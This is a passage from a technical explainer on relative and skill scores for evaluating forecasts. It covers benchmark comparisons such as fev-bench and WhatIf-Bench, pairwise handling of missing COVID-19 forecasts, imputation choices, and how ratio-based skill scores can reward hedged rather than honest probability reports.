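| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% | 52.4% | 23.7% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% | 33.1% | 2.3% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

The first five are pretrained models, which learned from large collections of data and can forecast a new series without further training. Chronos-2 leads on every measure. Its win rate of 91.4% corresponds to an average rank of about 2.7 out of 21. Amazon researchers developed both Chronos-2 and fev-bench, but Chronos-2 also did well on the TIME benchmark of Qiao and colleagues, who don't work at Amazon.

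Lower down, the two measures sometimes disagree. On the quantile loss, CatBoost has more skill than the statistical ensemble but a much lower win rate. The ratio of their relative scores is 0.770/0.793 = 0.97, so CatBoost's geometric mean loss is about 3% lower. The measures can disagree this way if CatBoost usually loses by a little and sometimes wins by a lot. For example, if its loss were 10% higher than the ensemble's on 65 tasks and 23% lower on the other 35, it would lose most of the comparisons but still have a 3% lower geometric mean loss. The published win rates also include each model's results against 19 others, so narrow wins over those models may have raised the ensemble's win rate.

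CatBoost's lead in skill also depends on the mix of tasks. When Shchur and colleagues gave each of the seven fields equal weight, the ensemble had slightly more skill, 21.5% to 20.6%. When they gave equal weight to groups of tasks with different time steps, such as hourly or monthly data, the ensemble led by 23.2% to 20.5%. It had the higher win rate with both of these weightings and with the original one. The ensemble's skill may also have been lowered by its four time-outs, which the benchmark scored as seasonal naive forecasts.

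AutoETS, an automated version of exponential smoothing, shows how much a few large ratios can matter. It has a higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast, but its geometric mean loss is 27% higher. Its skill on point forecasts is slightly positive, so the high loss probably comes from the uncertainty it attached to some forecasts. If AutoETS had a skill of 5.5% on most tasks, about six tasks at the benchmark's maximum ratio of 100 would lower its overall skill to −27%. The win rate is more informative about which model is usually better, but a user who needs to avoid occasional very bad forecasts would learn more from the skill score here.

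### GIFT-Eval, TIME and WhatIf-Bench

Like fev-bench, three other recent benchmarks divide each task's loss by a baseline's and take the geometric mean over tasks, but they differ in other ways:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main probabilistic loss | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench | 100 | Quantile loss, scaled by each series' past seasonal changes | Seasonal naive |
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | Quantile loss, divided by the total of the outcomes | Seasonal naive |
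| TIME | 98 | CRPS, calculated from quantiles | Seasonal naive |
| WhatIf-Bench | 37,665 | Quantile loss, divided by the total of the outcomes | Naive |

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) is meant to be a broad test for pretrained models. Salesforce, the company behind it, says it has 28 datasets with over 144,000 series. As in TIME, many datasets appear in several tasks with different horizons. The public leaderboard also ranks models by MASE and CRPS.

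In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) used GIFT-Eval to compare artificial training data for small forecasting models. They trained one version of Moirai-Small on data from a single generator and another on a mixture from 11. The single-generator version had a 1.9% lower MASE but won only 47% of the tasks. This is another mild disagreement between the two measures, although the difference in MASE was within the margin of error. The measures agreed for another model, Chronos-T5-Mini, whose single-generator version had a 10% higher MASE and won 34% of the tasks.

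Qiao and colleagues used GIFT-Eval's method of dividing and averaging in TIME, but chose datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never included, which reduces the risk that a pretrained model has already seen the test data. The three best of the 12 models in TIME were Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex, the same three that lead fev-bench.

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the effect of a planned change, such as a new setting in a water network. The series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and the researchers add known effects of the covariates. In about half of the tasks, the future covariates repeat past values ("replay"), and in the rest they go beyond their past range ("novel").

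Skill and win rate put different models first on WhatIf-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model, has a higher skill score than t0-gamma, a pretrained forecasting model (72.5% compared with 64.5%), but t0-gamma has the higher win rate (66.2% compared with 63.2%). Claude's largest advantage is on road traffic, where its relative score is less than half of t0-gamma's (0.12 compared with 0.25). It does worse than t0-gamma on water networks, which provide the most tasks, with a relative score about a third higher (0.54 compared with 0.41).

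Part of the disagreement comes from how the benchmark scores language models. Ashok and colleagues asked them only for a median, because asking for many quantiles led to formatting errors, while t0-gamma gave nine quantiles. Giving only a median puts language models at a disadvantage on the quantile loss, and this can turn narrow wins into losses without removing large leads. When Ashok and colleagues compared only the medians by absolute error, Claude led on both skill (72.5% to 58.4%) and win rate (68.6% to 60.6%).

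The naive forecast is the baseline because it does not use covariates, so it gives the same forecast for a replay task and a novel task with the same history. Linear regression does use covariates, and its skill against the naive forecast is 49% on replay tasks but −7% on novel ones. When linear regression is the baseline instead, several pretrained models seem to do about as well on novel tasks as on replay tasks, because linear regression does so much worse on the novel ones. The order of the models over all tasks is the same with either baseline.

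### Why scores from different benchmarks are not comparable

Chronos-2 has a skill of 47.3% on fev-bench and 50.8% on WhatIf-Bench, but this does not mean that it forecasts better on WhatIf-Bench. Its skill varies widely with the tasks, the loss and the baseline:

| Tasks | Loss | Baseline | Skill of Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench, all 100 | Scaled quantile loss | Seasonal naive | 47.3% |
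| fev-bench, all 100 | Scaled quantile loss | Naive | 64% |
| fev-bench, all 100 | MASE | Seasonal naive | 35.5% |
| fev-bench, subset of 20 | Scaled quantile loss | Seasonal naive | 51.1% |
| WhatIf-Bench, all | Quantile loss divided by total outcomes | Naive | 50.8% |
| WhatIf-Bench, all | Absolute error divided by total outcomes | Naive | 42.0% |
| WhatIf-Bench, all | Quantile loss divided by total outcomes | Linear regression | 32.2% |

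Chronos-2 has more skill on fev-bench than on WhatIf-Bench when the naive forecast is the baseline in both, which reverses the order in the headline figures. Even this comparison is not sound, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how they scale the loss.

A model's skill score depends on the choice of tasks, even when the loss and the baseline are the same. Shchur and colleagues chose a 20-task subset of fev-bench to represent the full benchmark in quick tests. Its rankings are similar, but the statistical ensemble's skill is 28.1% on the subset and 20.7% on the full benchmark. The score also depends on the information the model receives. On 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates that change over time, Chronos-2's skill is 47.0% with the covariates and 40.9% without them.

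Whether a model beats the baseline can even depend on the loss. On GIFT-Eval, the single-generator version of Moirai-Small has a relative CRPS of 0.73 and a relative MASE of 1.05, so it is 27% better than the seasonal naive forecast on CRPS and 5% worse on MASE. A likely reason is that simple baselines describe uncertainty poorly. The naive forecast in WhatIf-Bench, for example, is a single value, so a model can beat it on the quantile loss just by giving sensible quantiles around an equally accurate median.

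A difference in baselines is the easiest to correct, because readers can convert results from one baseline to another if the tasks and loss are the same, as shown earlier. But limits on extreme ratios can make the conversion noticeably inexact. On WhatIf-Bench, it gives ridge regression, a close relative of linear regression, a skill of about −1% against linear regression, while the published figure is −5.6%. Readers cannot convert results between different tasks or losses this way. The analyst needs the forecasts or the losses on each task to calculate both results in the same way.

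Win rates are even harder to compare between benchmarks, because they also depend on which other models are included. Chronos-2 wins 91.4% of its comparisons on fev-bench but only 53.8% on WhatIf-Bench, which includes several newer forecasting models and four versions of large language models. Its win rate could fall further if stronger models are added, even if its forecasts stay the same.

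## What can be done when models have not forecast the same cases?

A relative score is fair only if the model's loss and the baseline's loss come from the same cases. This is hard to ensure when many teams take part, because some join late, miss deadlines or forecast only a few places, and some programs crash. Analysts can compare models only on the cases they share, fill in the missing losses, or combine comparisons between many pairs of models. These methods can give very different results.

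### Low averages from easy weeks

Suppose that deaths in an epidemic are easy to forecast one week and hard to forecast the next. The table shows the losses of a baseline and two epidemic models, P and Q. Model Q has no forecast for the hard week.

| Forecast | Loss, easy week | Loss, hard week | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Model P | 5 | 100 | 52.5 |
| Model Q | 9 | none | 9 |

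Q has by far the lowest average loss, and dividing it by the baseline's average gives a relative score of 9/55 = 0.16. But in the easy week, the only week all three forecast, Q's loss was almost twice P's.

The same thing happens with real data in *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to the forecast-scoring package scoringutils. The guide compares four models from the European COVID-19 hub. Three forecast both infections and deaths, while UMass-MechBayes forecast only deaths, which are far less numerous. UMass-MechBayes has an average WIS of 53, compared with 8,993 for the hub's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many models. On the 119 death forecasts that all four models made, the ensemble is better, averaging 41 against 50 for UMass-MechBayes.

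Gaps in time have a similar effect. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* points out that models tested mostly in periods with few infections get a low average WIS for that reason alone.

The simplest correction is to calculate the baseline's loss only on the cases that the model forecast. Q's relative score is then 9/10 = 0.90. However, the baseline may be easier to beat on some cases than others. Suppose its loss is 50 in a calm week and 100 in a week when the trend turns. Model R has a loss of 50 in both weeks, and model S forecasts only the second week, with a loss of 55. R's relative score is 100/150 = 0.67 and S's is 55/100 = 0.55. S gets the better score, although R had the lower loss in the only week that both forecast.

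### The pairwise method

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used the other models' results to adjust for such differences. Its method has three steps:

1. For each pair of models, the analyst takes the cases that both forecast and divides one model's mean WIS by the other's.
2. For each model, the analyst takes the geometric mean of its ratios to all the models, counting its ratio to itself as 1.
3. The analyst divides each model's geometric mean by the baseline's.

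Bracher (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness*, gives the formulas for the first two steps. Let $A_{ij}$ be the set of cases that models $i$ and $j$ both forecast, let $M$ be the number of models, and let $b$ be the baseline. Then

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\text{mean WIS of }i\text{ on }A_{ij}}{\text{mean WIS of }j\text{ on }A_{ij}},\qquad g_i=\left(\prod_{m=1}^{M}r_{im}\right)^{1/M},\qquad r_i=\frac{g_i}{g_b}$$

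If every model has forecast every case, each ratio $r_{im}$ is simply $L_i/L_m$, where $L_i$ is model $i$'s mean WIS over all cases. The losses of the other models then cancel:

$$r_i=\left(\prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{L_i/L_m}{L_b/L_m}\right)^{1/M}=\frac{L_i}{L_b}$$

With complete data, the method therefore gives the ordinary ratio of mean losses, whichever other models take part.

With missing forecasts, the score is still a geometric mean of $M$ factors:

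$$r_i=\left(\prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{r_{im}}{r_{bm}}\right)^{1/M}$$

Each factor estimates how the model compares with the baseline. Two of them, for $m=i$ and $m=b$, equal the direct ratio $r_{ib}$. The other $M-2$ compare the model with the baseline indirectly, through a third model.

In the example with R and S, S's loss was 1.1 times R's in the week they shared, and the baseline's loss was 1.5 times R's over both weeks. The indirect estimate for S is therefore 1.1/1.5 = 0.73. Combining it with the two direct estimates of 0.55 gives S a score of 0.61, the same as R's. With ten models identical to R, S would score 0.70 and each of the ten would score 0.65, correctly ranking S behind them. The correction works better when there are many opponents with few gaps in their forecasts.

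Bracher calls the main assumption "non-informative missingness". The indirect estimates are right if the ratio of two models' scores on the cases they share is the same as it would be on all cases. A team can therefore skip hard weeks without distorting its score if its forecasts for those weeks would have been as good, relative to the other models, as its forecasts for the weeks it did cover.

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) recommends using the method only for models that have forecast at least half of the cases, because no ratio can be computed for two models with no cases in common. It also suggests checking which forecasts are missing before scoring the models, since the gaps may be related to performance.

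### The Forecast Hub's results

The Hub's study, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, covers forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Each forecast had 23 quantiles, and teams had to forecast each of the next four weeks. A model was included if it covered at least 25 of 51 locations (the states and the whole country) in at least 47 of the 79 weeks (about 60%). Twenty-eight models were included, among them the baseline and the Hub's own ensemble.

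The overall scores cover only the 50 states. The researchers left out the territories because models often correctly predicted few or no deaths there, which would have lowered the average loss of any model that included them. They left out the national forecasts because their losses were so large that they would have dominated the averages. Some of the results were:

| Model | Number of forecasts | Relative WIS | Relative MAE |
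|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 14,260 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 14,660 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Karlen-pypm | 13,060 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 9,660 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Baseline | 15,460 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 11,770 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 12,204 | 3.17 | 2.74 |

After adjustment for missing forecasts, the ensemble's WIS was 39% lower than the baseline's. Eighteen models had a relative WIS below 1, but only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. Covid19Sim-Simulator had better point forecasts than the baseline but was overconfident, as its 95% intervals contained only 34% of the outcomes. The scores and rankings changed little when the researchers changed the participation thresholds or removed unusual observations.

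The researchers also ranked the models separately on each case, from 0 for the worst forecast to 1 for the best. This also adjusts for missing forecasts, because each model is compared only with others that forecast the same case. The ensemble ranked in the top half on more than 75% of its cases, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model.

In an earlier analysis of 12 models over 15 weeks from May to August 2020, Bracher compared the direct ratios with those implied by the pairwise scores. The two ratios were close for most pairs of models. For example, the ensemble's mean WIS was 0.51 times the baseline's on the cases they shared, and the pairwise scores implied a ratio of 0.52.

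GT-DeepCOVID was an exception. Its direct ratio to the baseline was 1.01, but the pairwise scores implied 0.88. It made no forecasts in the first week and covered 25 locations in the second and 48 by the last. The other models' results suggest that the baseline was unusually hard to beat on the cases that GT-DeepCOVID forecast. That may be correct, but the 12% improvement depends entirely on indirect comparisons.

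Researchers have since used the method for other forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* applies it to forecasts of infections. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) applies it to estimates of each virus variant's share, and warns that some of its results may compare scores from different sets of estimates.

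### Other models can change the score

When forecasts are missing, a model's pairwise score depends on which other models take part. For P and Q in the first example, the scores are:

| Forecasts in the comparison | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and P | 0.95 | – |
| Baseline and Q | – | 0.90 |
| Baseline, P and Q | 0.77 | 1.12 |

Adding P makes Q look worse than the baseline, although Q's loss was 10% lower than the baseline's in the only week Q forecast. Q's two direct estimates are both 0.90. The indirect estimate through P is (9/5)/(110/105) = 1.72, because it compares Q with P in the easy week only, but the baseline with P over both weeks. The geometric mean of the three estimates is 1.12.

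P's score improves from 0.95 to 0.77 when Q joins. The indirect estimate for P uses only the easy week, when P's loss was half the baseline's. In the hard week P was no better than the baseline, so the assumption that relative performance is the same on shared cases as on all cases is false here. If ten copies of Q joined, P's score would be 0.56. In a comparison of 28 models, only two of the 28 estimates behind each score are direct.

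This can also affect rankings on real data. If infections and deaths are pooled, the published averages for the four European models imply pairwise scores of 0.47 for UMass-MechBayes and 0.50 for the ensemble. UMass-MechBayes ranks ahead even though the ensemble was better on the deaths that both forecast. The baseline was much weaker on deaths than on infections, which favors UMass-MechBayes because it forecast only deaths.

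An older version of the software, described in *pairwise_comparison*, leaves the baseline out of the other models' geometric means. That change alone would put the ensemble ahead. A better solution is to score infections and deaths separately.

### Large locations still dominate

The pairwise method takes the geometric mean over opponents, not over locations. Each ratio uses ordinary averages of the WIS, so large states and weeks with many deaths have the most influence, as Bracher notes. Suppose the baseline's mean WIS is 200 in a large state and 2 in a small one. A model that matches the baseline in the large state and halves its WIS in the small one has a relative score of 201/202 = 0.995. The geometric mean of the two states' ratios would be 0.71.

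Long horizons also get more weight. In the Hub's study, the baseline's average WIS was 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead, so the four-week forecasts had about twice the weight of the one-week ones.

One remedy is to report each location separately. The ensemble's relative WIS was about 0.4 in New York and 0.9 in Vermont. Another is to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, as *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* recommends. For a point forecast, the loss is then

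$$|\ln f-\ln y|=\left|\ln\frac{f}{y}\right|$$

A forecast of 100 for an outcome of 200 has the same loss as a forecast of 10,000 for an outcome of 20,000. For small errors, this loss is close to the percentage error.

The logarithmic loss also measures errors in the growth rate. If infections start at $y_0$ and grow at an average rate $\gamma$, they reach $y_0e^{\gamma t}$ after $t$ weeks. A forecast based on a growth rate of $\hat\gamma$ has a loss of $t\,|\hat\gamma-\gamma|$. Suppose weekly infections double from 100 to 200 and then to 400. A forecast of no growth gives 100 for the final week and is wrong by 300, while a forecast of fourfold weekly growth gives 1,600 and is wrong by 1,200. Both are wrong about weekly growth by a factor of two, so both have a logarithmic loss of 1.39.

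Logarithms even out the weights best when uncertainty grows in proportion to the size of the numbers. The best possible forecast of a normally distributed outcome has an expected CRPS of about $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, where $\sigma$ is the outcome's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20% of the expected number, the expected CRPS is about 5.6 for a place with 50 expected infections and 564 for a place with 5,000. After taking logarithms, both are about 0.11. If the variance equals the expected number, as in a Poisson distribution, taking square roots evens out the weights instead.

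The study applied this approach to forecasts from the European hub, adding 1 to every number because zero has no logarithm. The approach changed the models' rankings, whether the researchers grouped the results by date, location or type of forecast. It penalised models more for missing the start of a rise and less for missing the fall after a peak.

The disadvantage is that tiny errors in small places can matter too much. With 1 added to both the forecast and the outcome, a forecast of 0 for an outcome of 1 has the same loss as a forecast of 999 for an outcome of 1,999.

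Analysts can apply the pairwise method to log-transformed scores, but taking logarithms doesn't compensate for missing forecasts. hubEvals, a software package for evaluating forecast hubs, supports both relative scores and transformed scales.

### Shared cases and participation rules

Comparing models only on the cases they have all forecast requires no assumption about the missing forecasts, provided that the conclusions are only about those cases. Applying the conclusions to other cases assumes that the models' relative performance would be the same there. In the first example, only the easy week would remain, with relative scores of 0.5 for P and 0.9 for Q. These scores are fair for the easy week, but they leave out the hard week, when P was no better than the baseline.

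The restriction can also remove most of the data if a single model has many gaps. In the European example, it left only 119 of the 256 cases because one model had no forecasts of infections.

Participation rules limit this loss by excluding models with too many gaps. Anyone who uses these rules assumes that the remaining gaps are small or harmless, and that readers don't need results for the excluded models. The Hub's researchers acknowledge that their rules may have excluded valuable methods that teams applied to only a few places or weeks.

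A model could qualify for the Hub's evaluation by forecasting 25 locations in 47 weeks, which is only 29% of all combinations of location and week. Two such models might have no cases in common. In practice, models missed fewer cases than the rule allowed, and the model with the fewest forecasts had 62% as many as the baseline.

### Filling in the missing losses

An analyst can also impute the missing losses, which means replacing them with estimates. All models then have a loss for every case, and the score is again a simple ratio of averages. The results for the European models, calculated from the figures in scoringutils, depend heavily on the method:

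| Method | Hub ensemble | EpiNow2 | UMass-MechBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's average over its own cases | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.004 |
| Cases shared by all models | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Pairwise method | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Missing losses set to the average of the other models | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Missing losses set to the baseline's | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Missing losses set to the worst model's | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.07 |

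EpiNow2, which was missing only nine forecasts of deaths, gets the same score from all three kinds of imputation. UMass-MechBayes was missing all 128 forecasts of infections, so its score mostly reflects the imputed values. Losses on infections are much larger than losses on deaths, so imputing the baseline's losses gives the model a score of almost exactly 1, even though its loss on deaths was only a third of the baseline's.

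Filling in the average loss of the other models assumes that the missing forecast would have been typical. Filling in the baseline's loss assumes that it would have been no better than a simple forecast, which makes sense for a company that would use a simple forecast whenever its model failed. Filling in the worst loss penalizes the model rather than realistically estimating its loss, which is hard to justify for a team that never intended to forecast infections. The guide suggests the baseline as a reasonable default but says the choice needs more research.

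If entrants can choose when to take part, missing forecasts may need a penalty. Predico, a platform for forecasts of renewable power, gives a missing forecast the 75th percentile of that day's scores, according to Genov and colleagues. They consider leaving out failed forecasts defensible only if entrants can't choose their days, as in their own benchmark, where the organisers run every model.

In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues use two kinds of imputation. One replaces forecasts missing because of a crash or time-out with seasonal naive forecasts. This lowers the statistical ensemble's skill only slightly, from about 21.5% on the 96 tasks it completed to 20.7% on all 100.

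The second kind is for leaked tasks, where a pretrained model has already seen some of the benchmark's data during training. Shchur and colleagues replace the model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt, which forecasts one series at a time and had seen none of the data. It was the strongest such pretrained model when the benchmark was released. This replacement assumes that the model would have performed about as well as Chronos-Bolt without the leak. Developers have to report leaks themselves, so the substitute must not be so poor that it discourages reporting.

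Shchur and colleagues decided against dropping leaked tasks. Dropping them only for the affected model would mean scoring models on different tasks, and dropping them for all models would shrink the benchmark as more models were added.

They tested this choice by removing the ten tasks with a reported leak for at least one model. The ranking stayed the same on the remaining 90 tasks, and no listed skill score changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. But the test left out Moirai-2.0, which has the most leaked tasks, because removing all 28 of them would have shrunk the benchmark too much. Moirai-2.0's average loss is about 0.7% lower than Chronos-Bolt's across all 100 tasks, but the two have identical scores on those 28, so the difference on the other 72 is larger, at about 0.9%.

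### Testing how much the missing forecasts could matter

An analyst can calculate the best and worst possible results instead of choosing one value for each missing loss. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) does this in a comparison of methods for predicting people's survey answers. Its loss is always between 0 and 1, so each missing loss can take any value in that range. If one method's losses are missing for 5% of the answers, for example, the highest and lowest possible differences between the two methods' average losses are 0.05 apart.

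The researchers made 270 comparisons on the same 430 people. In 256 of them, the missing answers could not have changed which method did better in the sample. When the researchers also allowed for chance in the selection of people, only 102 comparisons remained conclusive.

These bounds are less useful for the WIS, which has no upper limit. In the first example, Q's loss in the hard week could be any value from zero upwards, so its relative score over both weeks could be any value from 9/110 = 0.08 upwards. The analyst can still calculate how large the missing loss would have to be to change the conclusion. Q's total loss would be higher than P's if its loss in the hard week was above 96, and higher than the baseline's if it was above 101. Both thresholds are close to 100, the loss that P and the baseline each had that week, so the analyst cannot tell from the available data whether Q is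 better than either of them overall.

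## Do relative scores reward honest forecasts?

A forecaster can sometimes get a better relative score by reporting something other than what they believe. The incentive is strong when an analyst calculates a separate ratio for each forecast, and it nearly disappears when enough independent forecasts go into one ratio. The same flaw can lead an analyst to choose the wrong model, even if nobody tries to manipulate the result.

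### Proper losses

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that forecasters often find it easier to analyse how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather, and called the resulting behaviour "hedging" or "playing the system". *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), about the scoring of US influenza forecasting contests, describes hedging more formally as the behaviour of a forecaster who believes a distribution $F$ but issues a different distribution $G$ that has a better expected score if $F$ is true.

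The Brier score removes this temptation. If a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected loss for that day is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when $p=q$. If the forecaster believes the probability is 30%, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.30 for a report of 0% and 0.70 for a report of 100%. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The Brier score is strictly proper, which *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) also shows with this decomposition.

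Some reasonable-looking losses are improper. If the loss is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, the expected loss in the same example is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at 0%. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that this loss favours rounding every probability except 50% to 0% or 100%.

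A point forecast is honest if it reports the feature of the forecaster's probability distribution that the organiser asked for, such as the mean or median. Reporting the mean minimises expected squared error, and reporting the median minimises expected absolute error.

### Murphy's result

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that skill scores built from the Brier score are improper, meaning that they encourage hedging. The score he studied for individual forecasts could encourage a lot of hedging, but the one for collections of forecasts generally encouraged only a little.

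A single day is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline gives a 20% probability of rain and the forecaster believes that the probability is 30%. The baseline's Brier loss is 0.8² = 0.64 if it rains and 0.2² = 0.04 if it stays dry. The forecaster's expected relative score is therefore

$$0.3\,\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.64}+0.7\,\frac{p^2}{0.04}=0.469(1-p)^2+17.5p^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

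$$p=\frac{0.469}{0.469+17.5}=0.026$$

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% maximizes expected skill by reporting 2.6%. Dividing by 0.04 multiplies the loss on a dry day by 25, while dividing by 0.64 multiplies the loss on a rainy day by only about 1.6, so it is better to report a low chance of rain and keep the dry-day loss small. The expected skill is 54% for a report of 2.6% and −80% for the honest report, so an honest forecaster looks much worse than the baseline even if the forecaster's belief is correct.

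For a baseline probability $b$ and a belief $q$, the best report $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^2$$

The baseline of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, so the forecaster should divide their own odds by 16:

| Belief | Report with the best expected skill |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 54% |

If the baseline gives a 20% chance of rain, even a forecaster who agrees with it gets the best expected relative score by reporting 1.5%. A baseline above 50% rewards forecasters for reporting a probability higher than they believe. There is no distortion at 50%, because the baseline has the same loss whether or not it rains.

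### Denominators that depend on the outcome

The distortion arises because the denominator depends on what happens. If the divisor is $B(y)$ when the outcome is $y$, and the forecaster's beliefs have density $q(y)$, the expected ratio is

$$\int \frac{L(f,y)}{B(y)}\,q(y)\,dy=\int L(f,y)\,\frac{q(y)}{B(y)}\,dy$$

The forecaster does best by reporting as if their beliefs were $q(y)/B(y)$, rescaled to add up to 1. *Properization* (2018) shows that, in general, multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Percentage errors apply such a weight by dividing by the outcome, which is why they favour low forecasts.

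Dividing each absolute error by the baseline's error and averaging the ratios gives forecasters an incentive to copy the baseline. If a continuous outcome could fall anywhere around the baseline's forecast, it might land so close to that forecast that the ratio becomes enormous. These cases make the expected ratio infinite for every forecast except one identical to the baseline's, whose ratio is always 1.

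Dividing a loss by a constant fixed before the outcomes are known doesn't change which forecast is best to report. The MASE's denominator comes from past data, so the MASE still rewards reporting the median. The constant can differ between series, because a weighted sum of proper losses is also proper if the weights are positive.

Jolliffe and Stephenson make the same point about the Brier skill score. Its denominator is often $b(1-b)$, the loss that always forecasting the long-run rate $b$ would have over many cases. If $b$ comes from other data, this denominator is a constant and the skill score is proper. If $b$ is the share of rainy days in the test period, the outcomes affect the denominator and the score is no longer proper. The denominator also depends on the outcomes if an analyst takes $b$ from other data but divides by the loss that forecasting $b$ actually had on the test days.

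With the fixed denominator, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the expected relative scores in the rain example are:

| Report | Expected relative score |
|---|---|
| 2.6% | 1.78 |
| 20% (the baseline) | 1.38 |
| 30% (honest) | 1.31 |

With a fixed denominator, an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but the baseline no longer scores 1. Rain was more likely than usual, which made the day harder to forecast, and the denominator cannot adjust for that. The honest forecaster has an expected skill of −31% despite being better than the baseline.

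*FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to test AI agents, includes a proof that its Brier skill score is strictly proper for each individual question. Such a proof can hold for a Brier score divided by a baseline's loss only if the divisor is the same whichever answer is correct.

Meteorologists have also looked for scores that give every uninformed forecast the same expected value, a property called equitability. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that equitability conflicts with propriety for a wide class of scores that average a separate loss for each forecast. If it rains on 20% of days, the Brier score, which is proper, gives a constant forecast of 50% a worse expected score than a constant forecast of 20%, while an equitable score must give both the same. According to *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026), researchers have since found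 scores with both properties. But these are not strictly proper, and some badly wrong forecasts can score as well as the right one.

### Many forecasts in one ratio

The distortion shrinks when the analyst adds up the losses over many cases before dividing. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 30% on each of $K$ independent days, and the baseline is 20% every day. The relative score is the forecaster's total loss divided by the baseline's total loss. The results are:

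| Days in the ratio | Best report | Expected skill, honest report | Expected skill, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | −80% | 54% |
| 2 | 5.6% | −53% | 28% |
| 5 | 14.3% | −17% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 22.5% | −2.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 29.4% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| No limit | 30% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

If one day is rainy instead of dry, the baseline's total rises by 0.6. With 100 days the expected total is 22, so one day's weather changes the denominator by less than 3%. Hedging then changes the report by about half a percentage point and gains almost nothing. This agrees with Murphy's finding that the collective skill score is approximately strictly proper for collections of at least 100 forecasts.

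Statisticians call such scores asymptotically proper, meaning that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of cases grows. Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, concludes that skill scores need a large sample. Gneiting and Raftery specify that the forecasts must be independent. A hundred forecasts for neighbouring towns on the same day may protect much less against hedging than a hundred for separate days, because one storm can change most of the outcomes at once.

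Rare events also require more cases. Suppose the baseline and the forecaster both give an event a 1% probability. The baseline's expected loss is then about 0.01 per case, but a single occurrence adds 0.98 to its total. It would take about 3,600 cases, instead of 100, to make the denominator as insensitive to one outcome as in the rain example.

Whether a relative score rewards honest forecasts depends on the number of cases in each ratio. Taking the arithmetic mean of a thousand single-day ratios doesn't help, because each ratio still rewards a report of 2.6%.

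### Expected losses and actual losses

Pohle and colleagues seem to contradict Murphy. They write that skill scores give the same ranking as expected losses "and thus incentivize the forecaster correctly".

Both are right, because they mean different things by a skill score. Pohle and colleagues divide one expected loss by another. In the rain example, the baseline's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22, which is a fixed number. The relative score is then

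$$\frac{0.21+(p-0.3)^2}{0.22}$$

This is lowest at 30%, where the skill is 4.5%. Murphy's result concerns the ratio that an analyst calculates from actual outcomes. The expected value of that ratio, $E[L/B]$, generally differs from the ratio of the expected values, $E[L]/E[B]$.

Contest organisers can reward forecasters only based on the outcomes that occurred, so they face Murphy's problem. An analyst with a long test period closely approximates the quantity that Pohle and colleagues define.

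Some of the disagreement over skill scores, however, came from an error. In 2004, Simon Mason claimed that the Brier skill score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery replied that his claim rests on unjustified approximations and is generally incorrect, and Jolliffe and Stephenson agreed that it is wrong when the long-run rate is calculated from the test sample.

### Geometric means of a few forecasts

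A geometric mean removes the baseline's effect on the best report. The logarithm of a ratio is $\ln L-\ln B$, and the forecaster's report affects only the first term. But the logarithm distorts the incentive, because cutting an error from 1 to 0.1 earns as much credit as cutting it from 100 to 10. A forecaster can therefore gain by being almost exactly right on some occasions and badly wrong on others.

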